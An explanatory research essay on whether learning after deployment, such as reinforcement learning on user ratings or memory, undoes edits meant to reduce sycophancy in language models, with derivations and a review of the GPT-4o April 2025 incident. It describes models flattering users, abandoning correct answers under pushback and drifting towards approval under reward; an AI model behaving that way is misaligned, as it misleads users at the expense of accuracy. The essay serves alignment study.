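# Whether learning after deployment undoes or strengthens an edit to a model's internal goals

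## Internal goal edits and learning after release

An *internal goal edit* is a targeted change to a large language model's internals, meant to alter what the model tends to pursue across many situations and not only how it answers one question. Developers can use it to change a model's habits without retraining the whole system. Several research groups have tried this on *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. But some models keep learning after release, from user ratings, task outcomes or records of earlier conversations, and this learning may undo the edit. According to one claim, continued training erodes an edit only when the training gradient, which determines how the model's weights change, points against the edited behaviour. If that is right, developers could predict which edits will last by working out which way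 the later training pushes.

A model is a network of simple units called neurons, and each connection between them has a numerical *weight* that sets how strongly one neuron influences another. *Activations* are the values the neurons take while the model processes a particular text. They change with every input, whereas the weights change only during training. Training adjusts the weights to raise some score. The *gradient* of the score lists, for each weight, how fast the score would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. A small step along the gradient is the quickest way to raise the score, and training repeats this step many times. In reinforcement learning, each response receives a numerical *reward*, which might be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and the score is the average reward. The *policy* is the model's probability distribution over responses to each prompt.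 A model that corrects a certain false claim 60% of the time has a different policy from one that corrects it 90% of the time, even if both have learned the same facts. Training on rewards shifts probability towards the responses that scored better than the rest.

### Edits against sycophancy

One way to edit a model is to train only a few of its neurons further. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) did this with two sizes of Google's open model Gemma-2 in *A Few Bad Neurons*. They first ran the model's activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as a long list of features, most of which are zero on any given text. The hope is that each feature matches a recognisable concept. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each feature a weight, to predict from these features whether a response is sycophantic. Finally, they traced the largest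 weights back to individual neurons and kept about 3% of the neurons in the layers they searched.

The fine-tuning data paired pushy prompts with answers that did not give in to the pressure. In one example, the user says an expert panel has classified the German group Die Brücke as Impressionist, and the target answer is Expressionism. During training, O'Brien and colleagues zeroed the gradient for every neuron outside the chosen set and penalized drift from the original model's outputs.

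The paper's main test offers the model two answers, one of which flatters the user's stated views, and counts how often the model picks the flattering one. On the smaller model, the rate fell from 91% to 50% for questions about language-processing research and from 90% to 50% for philosophy. On the larger model, it fell from 99% to 83% and from 99% to 61%, respectively. For political questions, it rose from 50% to 80% on the smaller model and from 74% to 86% on the larger, although the paper's text lists politics among the improvements. Choosing at random would also give a rate of 50%, so this test cannot show whether the smaller model stopped giving weight to the user's views or became less able to tell the two answers apart.

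No further training is needed if one can find neurons that already do the right thing and amplify them. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) ran pairs of prompts through a model, one with a correct premise and one with a false premise. For each neuron, they multiplied the change in its activation between the two runs by how strongly its output pushes the first word of the reply towards "No" and away from "Yes". A neuron scores high only if it both reacts to the false premise and influences the answer. They then doubled the output of the ten highest-scoring neurons.

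The small edit had a large effect. On 200 prompts built on common misconceptions, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B corrected the user 63% of the time after the edit, up from 49% before. The smaller Qwen3.5-2B went from 52% to 88%. Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on 50 prompts that were not used to choose the neurons, and corrections rose from 44% to 72%. Multiplying by five made the text less coherent, which left little room for a stronger edit.

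The third approach leaves the original weights alone and edits the activations while the model runs. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, worked on mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through a few of many specialised subnetworks. They began with a stricter definition of sycophancy. A model that agrees with a user who happens to be right has done nothing wrong, so they put each question twice, with the user's opinion and without it, and measured how far the opinion alone moved the model towards the user's answer. If s is the model's score for the answer the user favours minus its score for the other, the quantity to remove is

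Δ = s(opinion stated) − s(opinion removed).

The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the two conditions to get a "belief direction", and trained small gates that use the current activations to set how much of that direction to subtract. The gates removed 90% of the shift in the model OLMoE, 63% in Qwen1.5-MoE and 32% in IBM's Granite. They also reduced the models' general knowledge, with scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, falling to between 82% and 89% of the unedited level. Simply instructing the models to be objective increased the shift in all three.

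### A changed goal or a changed behaviour

Developers hope that a "goal edit" changes a model's goals, but they measure the *edited behaviour*, which is the observable tendency the edit targets. They express it as a rate, such as how often the model agrees with a false claim. If an edit had weakened a general inclination to please people, the effect should also appear in other subjects, under other phrasings and over longer conversations, but there is little evidence that it does.

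O'Brien and colleagues found less flattery in philosophy and more in politics, which a single weakened goal does not easily explain. They also tested only single replies. Hassani and colleagues come closer to measuring a disposition, because they isolate the effect of the user's opinion. However, their edit acts only at the point where the model commits to a multiple-choice answer, and they leave free-form text to later work.

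The clearest warning comes from Liu and colleagues' experiments with switching neurons off. They let Qwen3.5-2B answer 30 questions correctly and then had the user object. The unedited model abandoned its correct answer 36.7% of the time, and with twenty neurons off it never did. But with only ten neurons off, the rate at which the model corrected false premises fell from 51.5% to zero. Liu and colleagues explain both results by a single tendency to second-guess whatever has just been stated, which leads the model to correct a user's false statement but also to retreat from its own true one. On this account, doubling the neurons' activity strengthens second-guessing rather than honesty, and might well make the model give in more often under pressure. They tested doubling only on prompts that contained a falsehood, so that risk remains untested.

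Some of these edits have even shallower effects. When asked to confirm that London is the capital of France, the model with ten neurons switched off began by agreeing but then named Paris, so the edit had changed its opening word without changing its knowledge. Refusals in Qwen3-4B showed a similar pattern. Switching off fifty neurons changed the form of the reply to 80% of 520 harmful requests, but the model complied with only three.

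These edits change behaviour, some more broadly than others, and it is an open question how much of a goal lies beneath that behaviour. A narrow edit may not last as long, because it leaves other routes back to the old behaviour. When Liu and colleagues compared a Qwen model before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, all the weight changes large enough to detect were in the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and none were in the fifty neurons their method had picked out. Training had apparently changed the signals reaching those neurons but not the neurons themselves. Later training could do the same to an edit, so the flattery could return even if all ten doubled neurons stayed doubled. *Erosion* therefore has to mean that, during later learning, the edited behaviour moves back towards its level before the edit, whether or not the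 edited weights change.

### Four arrangements after release

An edit can erode only if there is a *deployment-time learning signal*, which is any feedback gathered in use that changes the model's later behavior through its weights or its memory. Whether there is one depends on how the developer runs the model after release.

In the simplest arrangement, the weights are frozen. Anthropic tells developers that it does not update the weights of an existing model identifier, and that a new version gets a new identifier. S&P Global (2026) says that most generative systems in use leave their weights unchanged, and that much of their apparent learning comes from the text in the prompt. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. A model with frozen weights and no memory does no later learning that could erode an edit.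 A stubborn user may still talk such a model out of a correct answer, but the edit had that weakness from the start, and the next conversation begins with the same weights.

In the second arrangement, periodic retraining on user data, the developer collects ratings or conversations over weeks or months, trains on them and releases the result as a new version. The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its rewards. Outsiders cannot easily establish how common this practice is in 2026. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, described most other providers as training on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work and releasing a new model every few months. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a mid-2026 essay, argues that the big laboratories waste nearly everything their models encounter in use. If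 the developer trains the new version from an older, unedited copy, the edit has to be made again because that copy never had it, not because training eroded it.

Frequent online reinforcement learning shortens the time between model updates from months to hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trained its coding model Composer this way, using users' reactions as rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. (Cursor has been called Grok Build since 30 November 2026, after SpaceX bought the company; Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026.) Cursor called such frequent updates unusual. After an edit to its internal goals, a model trained this way would be updated on new rewards several times a day.

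The last arrangement adds memory to a frozen model. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, this is already standard in Claude and ChatGPT, where software condenses past conversations into a profile of the user and places it at the start of each new one. The weights stay fixed, but the model's behaviour can drift as that text changes. Agents can also revise their own written instructions based on experience. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes memory and revised instructions as the part of continual learning that is already arriving. Routine weight updates are the harder part, because a company must first be able to catch poisoned feedback, check for lost abilities and roll back a bad change.

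The distinction between memory and weights may blur. In Google's experimental Titans design, a small memory module updates its own weights while the model runs. According to the *Overhang* essay, the largest Titans model tested had 760 million parameters, and no frontier model could yet learn in its weights this way. The essay says such learning matters because much safety work assumes that people will use the same model that was tested.

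In 2026, general chatbots usually have frozen weights and a memory feature, with a new model released every so often. Continuous training on user reactions does happen, but the documented example comes from coding.

### The claim in two halves

A learning signal can oppose an edit, support it, or be unrelated to it, depending on what it rewards. If an edit made a model less sycophantic, user ratings that favour flattery are *opposing*, because they reward the behaviour the edit removed. A reward for factually correct answers when the user is mistaken is *supporting*. A reward for tidy code formatting is probably *unrelated*, because it favours neither flattery nor candour.

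The claim is that continued training erodes an edit only when its gradient points against the edited behaviour, meaning that a small training step would move the measured rate back towards its value before the edit. As worded, this makes an opposing gradient necessary for erosion, so nothing else erodes the edit. People who rely on the claim usually also want an opposing gradient to be sufficient, so that it does erode the edit whenever it is present. A developer who wants to predict trouble needs both.

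Either half of the claim could be wrong while the other is right. If an edit holds even though the reward favours the old behaviour, that would be evidence against sufficiency. This could happen if the edited model rarely flatters anyone, leaving users few flattering responses to reward, or if the developer penalises the policy for straying far from the edited model. Evidence against necessity would be an edit that fades under training unrelated to the edit.

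A training signal can "point against" an edit by rewarding the behaviour the edit removed, or by producing a training step that moves the weights back towards that behaviour. These can differ because the same neurons serve several behaviours. For example, a reward for a quite different skill might shift shared weights in a way that brings the flattery back. Under the first meaning, this example shows that a signal need not point against the edit to undo it. Under the second, the claim that it must still holds, but it is nearly a truism. It amounts to saying that a small enough step restores the old behaviour when it points towards the old behaviour, and finding out whether it does requires measuring the gradient. Even this version can fail over a long training run, because the gradient changes as the weights move and a direction measured at the start may not hold.

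The wording fits memory worst of all. A frozen model that keeps a growing file of notes has no training gradient after release, so on a literal reading its edit can never erode. If a file full of flattering exchanges brings the flattery back, then either the "only when" is false for the most widely used setup in 2026, or "gradient" must be replaced by something broader, such as the direction in which any learning signal pushes the behaviour.

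## How to calculate which way a learning signal pushes an edited behaviour

Let θ be a model's weights. Training after release raises some score J(θ), the *deployment objective*, which is usually the average reward and sometimes includes a penalty. Let G(θ) be the rate of the edited behaviour. Training follows the gradient of J and does not use G, so any change in G is a side effect, but one can still calculate its direction in advance.

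### The inner-product rule

A plain gradient step of size η takes the weights from θ to θ + η∇J, where ∇J is the gradient of J. Over a short enough distance, G is almost a straight line, and each weight contributes its slope (its entry in ∇G) times the distance it moved. Adding up the contributions gives

G(θ + η∇J) − G(θ) ≈ η⟨∇G, ∇J⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and sums the results. The error shrinks with the square of the step size, so halving the step size cuts the error to about a quarter. *GRACE* (2026), a method for choosing which reasoning data to train on, uses the same expansion to score each step of a worked solution by how much training on that step would lower a target loss.

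Suppose the edit made a model less sycophantic, and G is its rate of sycophancy. If the inner product is positive, the training step raises sycophancy and starts to undo the edit. If it is negative, the step lowers sycophancy further. If it is zero, the rate does not change to first order, however large the two gradients are.

If a toy model with two weights has ∇G = (1, −2) and ∇J = (5, 1), the inner product is 5 − 2 = 3, so a plain gradient step on this reward makes the model more sycophantic.

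But developers rarely train language models with plain gradient steps. The default optimiser in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, an open-source tool for reinforcement learning on language models, is AdamW, which divides each weight's movement by the recent size of its gradient. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each gradient entry, so both weights in the toy model move up by the same amount. The relevant product is now 1 − 2 = −1, so the same reward now makes the model less sycophantic.

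*Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a paper on how fine-tuning revives privacy risks, replaces η∇J in this calculation with the optimiser's actual displacement δ, including momentum and weight decay, and sums the inner products over the whole run. The error at each step grows with the square of δ and with the curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Rescaling can change the sign, as in the toy model.

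*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) has some encouraging evidence that a first reading stays useful as training continues. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated topics. For each of a set of test prompts, the researchers measured how strongly a model preferred a misaligned continuation, and took the inner product of that preference's gradient with the first Adam step. Then they trained the model and measured the preference again at six checkpoints. The inner product correlated with the later change in preference at 0.77 to 0.80. The relationship was present by step 20 and had barely changed by step 375.

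In the same study, the first step pushed harder towards misalignment on insecure code than on identical code presented as educational, but after 375 steps judges found no such difference in the text the models wrote freely. The inner product was better at predicting a preference between fixed continuations, which is close to the quantity used in the calculation, than at predicting what a user would see. For an edit against sycophancy, this is a reason to define G on free responses where possible.

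### From weights to rewards

An inner product over billions of weights is a single number with no explanation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, obtained a result that is easier to interpret by leaving the weights out. They asked which probability distribution over responses would best solve the training problem if any distribution were allowed.

They studied a common problem, in which training maximises the reward minus a penalty for departing from a fixed *reference model*. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under the policy than under the reference model. The penalty has weight 1/β, so a larger β means stronger optimisation. For a given prompt, the best policy's probability for each response y is the reference model's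 probability multiplied by e^(βr(y)), where r(y) is the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

Shapira and colleagues assume that training starts from the reference model. Let g equal 1 for a sycophantic response and 0 for any other. They prove that training changes the average of g, which is the sycophancy rate, by exactly

Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance under the starting policy and Z is the average of e^(βr). A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So sycophancy rises on a prompt exactly when the starting model's sycophantic responses carry, on average, more of the exponential weight than its other responses do. Under weak optimisation, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately β Cov(g, r).

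For a yes/no behaviour this simplifies further. Say the behaviour has rate p, and the average reward is r₁ for responses that show it and r₀ for the rest. The average of g times r is pr₁. Subtracting the product of the two separate averages, p × (pr₁ + (1 − p)r₀), leaves

Cov(g, r) = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀).

The last factor is the *reward gap*, which alone determines the sign. The gap can be positive even if nobody rewards flattery on purpose. For example, if users like short answers and flattering answers happen to be shorter than corrections, a reward for brevity pushes against the edit.

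The comparison must be between responses to the same prompt. Users may give higher ratings in conversations where they are already right, and the model agrees more in those conversations too, but this correlation does not show how users would have rated a different response to the same prompt. Averaging the covariances computed for each prompt gives the change in the overall rate.

That averaging gives some prompts far more influence than others, because p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a rate of 50% and only about 0.01 at a rate of 1%. Suppose an edited model flatters 1% of the time on nine prompts out of ten and 50% of the time on the tenth. A reward that discourages flattery on the nine and encourages it equally strongly on the tenth will raise the average rate, because the tenth prompt has a weight of 0.25 and the other nine have a combined weight of only about 0.09.

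Shapira and colleagues tested whether the sign of the gap predicts the direction in which sycophancy changes. They used best-of-N, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. They first measured the gap for each prompt on a separate set of responses and found both positive and negative gaps. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. Best-of-N doesn't change the model's weights, so the experiment confirms how selection by reward changes the responses but doesn't test a training run.

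The theorem gives every prompt its own distribution, as if training on one prompt could not affect another, but a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, which matters a great deal for edits. If users only ask for help with code, there may be no false claims for the model to agree with, and so no examples from which to calculate the covariance. Any effect on sycophancy then comes through the shared weights, and only the inner product captures it.

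### How rare, very high rewards reverse the direction

The reward gap compares the average reward of sycophantic responses with that of honest ones. Under strong optimisation, the comparison is instead between averages of e^(βr), which give far more weight to the few highest rewards. Sycophancy rises if and only if this average is larger for sycophantic responses (m₁) than for honest ones (m₀). Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the two comparisons give different results.

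Suppose an edited model flatters 5% of the time. Every honest response earns a reward of 1. One in a hundred flattering responses delights the user and earns 10, and the rest earn 0. The average reward for flattery is 0.1, so the gap is −0.9. At β = 0.1, the signal supports the edit, and the rate of flattery falls from 5% to 4.6%. At β = 1, the signal works against the edit despite the negative gap. The rare delightful response has a weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, against 2.7 for an honest one, so the best policy flatters 81% of the time.

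The opposite can also happen. If flattery always earns 1, while one honest answer in a hundred earns 10 and the rest earn 0, flattery's average reward is 0.9 higher. Weak optimisation raises the rate of flattery from 5% to 5.4%, but optimisation at β = 1 lowers it to below 0.1%. In both cases the direction reverses at a β of about 0.39.

The covariance rule still holds here, but a covariance measured before training goes out of date as the policy changes. Shapira and colleagues also show that, as β increases, the rate always changes by the covariance under the policy reached so far. In the first example, the rare delightful responses gradually become more common, until they make up most of the flattery and flattery receives more reward than honesty. A developer who measured the gap only once, on the edited model's ordinary responses, would have the right sign for the start of training but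 the wrong one for the end.

A real training run may not get that far. The edited model gives the delightful response in one of every 2,000 answers, and training cannot reinforce a response it never samples. The theorem describes the best possible policy but not how long training takes to find it.

### Why a rare behaviour returns slowly

Replacing the rate p with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), makes the time easier to work out. The log-odds are zero at 50%, about −2.94 at 5% and about −6.91 at 0.1%. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed training in rounds, with a penalty in each round for departing from the previous round's policy. They show that, for a reward of 1 or 0, each round adds an amount to the log-odds. In the simplest version, that amount is the same whatever the current rate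 is.

Suppose users reward flattery over other replies by a constant gap, and each round of learning adds 0.1 to the log-odds of flattery. The 0.1 is arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter. If an edit cuts the rate of flattery to 5%, the rate reaches 50% in about 29 rounds. If a better edit cuts it to 0.1%, that takes about 69 rounds, so a starting rate fifty times lower only slightly more than doubles the time.

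Plain policy gradient takes ordinary gradient steps on the average reward. Suppose a model's only adjustable number is the log-odds of flattery. A small change in the log-odds changes the rate of flattery, p, by p(1 − p) times as much, so the gradient of the average reward is p(1 − p) times the gap. Each step therefore adds 0.1 × p(1 − p) to the log-odds instead of 0.1, so the steps are tiny when flattery is rare. The same changes in rate now take about 250 and 10,100 steps.

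Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which falls between these extremes. It samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Heckel and colleagues show that when rewards are 1 or 0, this division replaces the factor p(1 − p) with its square root. In the one-number model, with a reward of 1 for flattery and 0 for honesty, the three rules compare as follows.

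| Added to the log-odds at each step | Steps from 5% to 50% | Steps from 0.1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the idealised rounds) | about 29 | about 69 |
| 0.1 × √(p(1 − p)) (GRPO with unlimited samples) | about 83 | about 630 |
| 0.1 × p(1 − p) (plain policy gradient) | about 250 | about 10,100 |

Under plain policy gradient, the behaviour takes about 9,000 of the 10,100 steps to climb from 0.1% to 1%. Anyone who tests the model on a few hundred prompts during that time would see almost no change and might conclude that the edit was holding. The final rise from 10% to 50% takes only about 130 steps.

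These figures assume that training samples every possible response in its exact proportion, but real training draws only a few responses per prompt. Hugging Face defaults to eight, and Heckel and colleagues used eight or sixteen. The chance that a behaviour with rate p appears at least once among eight samples is 1 − (1 − p)⁸, which is 34% at a rate of 5% and 0.8% at a rate of 0.1%. A group without the behaviour carries no information about the reward gap, because it has no flattering response to compare with the honest ones.

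At the lower rate, only about two groups in a batch of 256 prompts would contain any flattery. For plain policy gradient, this scarcity leaves the average push unchanged but makes it erratic, with long stretches of little or no push and an occasional large one. For GRPO, it also removes most of the speed-up. With eight samples, GRPO can push a very rare behaviour at most about 2.6 times as hard as plain policy gradient can, so the 630 steps in the table are not achievable.

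Even a rewarded behaviour may become less common at first. Suppose a model answers honestly 98.9% of the time and gets a reward of 0.5, produces garbled text 1% of the time and gets no reward, and flatters 0.1% of the time and gets a reward of 1. The garbled text lowers the average reward to 0.4955, so honest answers score slightly above average and training reinforces them. If each kind of response has its own adjustable score, plain policy gradient raises the score for honest answers nearly nine times as fast as the score for flattery, because honest answers are so common. Flattery's share shrinks, although it gets the highest reward and the covariance formula gives an upward direction. Its share begins to grow only once training has removed most of the garbled text.

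Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping and note that it can make learning exponentially slow when the policy is almost certain of an inferior response. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) had already found that its guarantees weaken as the best action's probability becomes very small. Mei and Osband propose giving extra weight to responses that are both surprising and better than average. They prove that, for a limiting form of this method in simple choice problems, the time needed to leave such a policy grows only with the logarithm of the starting odds, much as in the idealised rounds. Researchers want this for ordinary learning, but for an edit that users' ratings oppose, it would remove most of the protection that a very low rate provides.

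Experiments suggest that the protection is unreliable. Heckel and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on an arithmetic puzzle that it initially solved 2.5% of the time. GRPO and a variant of plain policy gradient that subtracts the average reward of the other samples both raised the success rate to about 74% in 150 to 200 steps. The one-number model treats a single prompt in isolation. In a real model, some prompts start with above-average success rates, and what the model learns on those probably carries over to the rest through the shared weights. A model that flatters 0.1% of the time overall may do so fairly often on a few subjects, and the behaviour could spread from there.

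The protection is more plausible where the behaviour never occurs. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used GRPO to train another small Qwen model on school mathematics, and its average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. The model barely improved on questions where its initial success rate, estimated from 50 samples, was zero.

The direction of the push therefore doesn't determine how fast the behaviour changes. With a positive reward gap, an edit may disappear in 29 rounds or still be in place when the product is retired, depending on the starting rate, the algorithm and the number of samples.

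### What the reference model pulls towards

So far the starting model has also been the reference model. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) describes this as the usual arrangement, in which developers fine-tune a model, begin reinforcement learning from it and penalise departures from it. After an edit, the two can differ. A developer might edit the policy but keep an older checkpoint as the reference. Or the edit might be code that alters activations while the model runs, like the gates that Hassani and colleagues built, and the developer might forget to attach it to the reference model.

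A mistake here is costly because the best policy reweights the reference model's probabilities and not the starting model's. For a yes/no behaviour,

log-odds after training = log-odds under the reference + ln(m₁/m₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) for sycophantic and honest responses from the reference model. The edited rate appears nowhere in this equation.

Suppose the unedited model flattered 60% of the time, the edit reduced this to 5%, and the reference is the unedited model. Suppose also that the reward does not depend on flattery, so m₁ equals m₀ and the last term is zero. Training then returns the rate to 60%. A short run may end before the rate gets there, but every step in the one-number model moves it towards 60%.

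To hold the rate at 5%, the reward must shift the log-odds of flattery from those of 60% to those of 5%, a change of −2.94 − 0.41, or about −3.35. This cuts the odds of flattery by a factor of 28.5. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1 and all responses of one kind earn the same reward, flattering responses must earn 0.335 less than honest ones, whether because users dislike flattery or because of a deliberate penalty on agreement. If they earn less than honest ones but by a smaller margin, the edit still erodes.

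The strength of the pull also depends on the exact form of the penalty. GRPO's original penalty differs slightly from the KL divergence in the formula above because of how the algorithm estimates it from samples. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives the penalty's gradient for questions with two possible answers. The pull is proportional to (p − p_ref)/(p(1 − p)), where p_ref is the reference model's rate, and is zero only when the two rates are equal. At a rate of 5% and a reference rate of 60%, this is −11.6, against −3.35 for the ordinary penalty, so with the same penalty weight, GRPO's original penalty would pull about three and a half times as hard towards the old behaviour.

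In this case, the edit fades even though the reward is unrelated to sycophancy. The claim that only an opposing gradient erodes an edit still holds if J is the whole objective, including the penalty, because the penalty's gradient opposes the edit. Someone who looked only at the reward would have wrongly predicted that the edit would persist.

If the edited model is the reference, this pull vanishes. The penalty and its gradient are both zero at the start, so a reward that favours neither behaviour leaves the rate at 5%. If a reward that opposes the edit pushes the rate up, the penalty pulls it back towards the edit. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and flattery always earning 0.1 more than honesty, the log-odds rise by 1 and the rate settles at 12.5%. Further training doesn't raise it more, because every round uses the same reference model. Mroueh proves a comparable result for GRPO, whose success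 rate settles, under suitable conditions, at a level that depends on the reference model's rate and the penalty weight. In the flattery example, a reward difference of 0.5 would raise the rate to 89% even with this penalty.

The anchor protects the edit only while the reference model stays fixed. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) says the reference can be either the initial fine-tuned model or the previous policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a compromise in which developers periodically replace the reference with a recent snapshot of the model in training, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate and progress stalls. After each replacement, the penalty is measured from a model in which the edit has already partly eroded. In the example that stopped at 12.5%, every full period of training between replacements adds another 1 to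 the log-odds, and flattery passes 50% in the third. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that such resets improve ordinary training on human feedback, so developers have a reason to use them even though they weaken the protection for an edit.

Developers increasingly omit the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues note that recent work has dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, partly because it slows training. Hugging Face sets the penalty's weight to zero by default and describes leaving it out as common practice. Without the penalty, an unedited checkpoint left in place by mistake can't restore the flattery, but using an edited checkpoint doesn't limit it. If the reward favours flattery, nothing in the objective stops the rate at 12.5% or any other level below 100%.

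## User-satisfaction rewards and an edit against sycophancy

User ratings are the most obvious learning signal that could oppose an edit against sycophancy. If people give more thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, flattery has a positive reward gap, and the covariance rule predicts that training on those ratings will bring it back. A well-known product failure fits this prediction. Results from studies of what people and reward models favour are more mixed, and the same ratings can oppose the edit on some prompts and support it on others.

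### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, finishing the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

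The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback and memory. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains on many rewards at once and gives each a weight. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A restraint can fail in this way even if the primary reward itself stays the same. Suppose the primary reward scores flattery 0.1 below honesty, while user feedback scores it 0.3 above. If feedback makes up a share w of the total weight, the combined gap is

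0.3w − 0.1(1 − w) = 0.4w − 0.1.

If user satisfaction makes up 10% of the reward, flattery still lowers the total reward. Above 25%, flattery raises it. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its reward weights.

The tests before release did not detect the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small group and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But this kind of A/B test counts thumbs ratings and similar signs of approval, which the new reward was meant to increase, and none of OpenAI's release evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users had responded well.

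OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, saying that each change "may have" contributed and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. A shorter account from a few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and mentioned that the company already used thumbs ratings to shape its models. Neither account reports a training run with the new reward removed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery that reward caused.

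This was also not a test of an internal edit, because each of OpenAI's updates involves new post-training and a reward had restrained GPT-4o. An edit offers weaker protection than a restraining reward, which acts throughout training and counters flattery whenever it starts to grow. An edit is made once, and afterwards the model has only its low starting rate of flattery and perhaps a penalty for departing from the edited version. If a developer relied on an edit instead of a restraining reward and then trained on user ratings alone, nothing in the reward would counteract the ratings where they favoured flattery.

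### How often reward models favour agreement

Developers often train on the scores of a reward model, a network fitted to predict which responses people will prefer, instead of on raw ratings. Shapira and colleagues measured how often such models give agreement a higher score than correction. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. In another version of the test, the user responds to the first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

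For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The supportive responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for three reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

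These are the prompts on which the best-of-N experiment raised sycophancy; it lowered sycophancy on the rest. The responses used to measure the gap came from different models than the one best-of-N sampled from, so the sign carried over from one model's responses to another's. That is encouraging for developers who want to predict a reward's effect before training on it. Shapira and colleagues also found that a version of the sampled model with further reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the sampled model over the full set of prompts, even though correction scored higher on most of them.

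The researchers acknowledge that the 30–40% figure is weakened because the two sets of instructions may have changed the style of the responses as well as their content. Supportive answers may sound warmer or more confident, and a reward model might favour them for that alone. The figure also counts prompts and doesn't measure the size of the gaps. Every prompt in the test involved a mistaken user, which is not true of ordinary traffic.

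One might expect a reward model to favour agreement whenever most raters do, but it need not. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses, and the standard method sets the difference in reward between two responses equal to the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Suppose nine in ten flattering answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Flattery then wins 54% of all comparisons. But the average log-odds are

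0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09,

so flattery has the lower average reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however large a majority prefers agreement. With a reward of 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise, the gap is simply the difference between two thumbs-up rates, and a few dreadful answers cannot outweigh many mildly pleasing ones so easily. The same users could therefore oppose an edit through one feedback system and support it through another.

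### How people rate agreement

Most experiments find that people moderately prefer responses that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies in which participants rated responses about interpersonal conflicts. One used hypothetical cases and the other used live conversations with a model. In both, participants rated the sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality on average.

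Many people also choose sycophantic models when they have alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people each had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic model, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

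The closest evidence on how users would rate an edited model comes from Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026). They gave GPT-5.4-mini one of four sets of instructions. The "objective" version told the model to put accuracy first and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. The default version had no special instructions, and the other two were sycophantic to different degrees. After a simulated user argued repeatedly for a wrong answer, the model was correct 81.9% of the time with the objective version, 59.6% with the default and 8.7% with the most sycophantic version. The objective instructions therefore had roughly the effect a developer would want from an edit against sycophancy.

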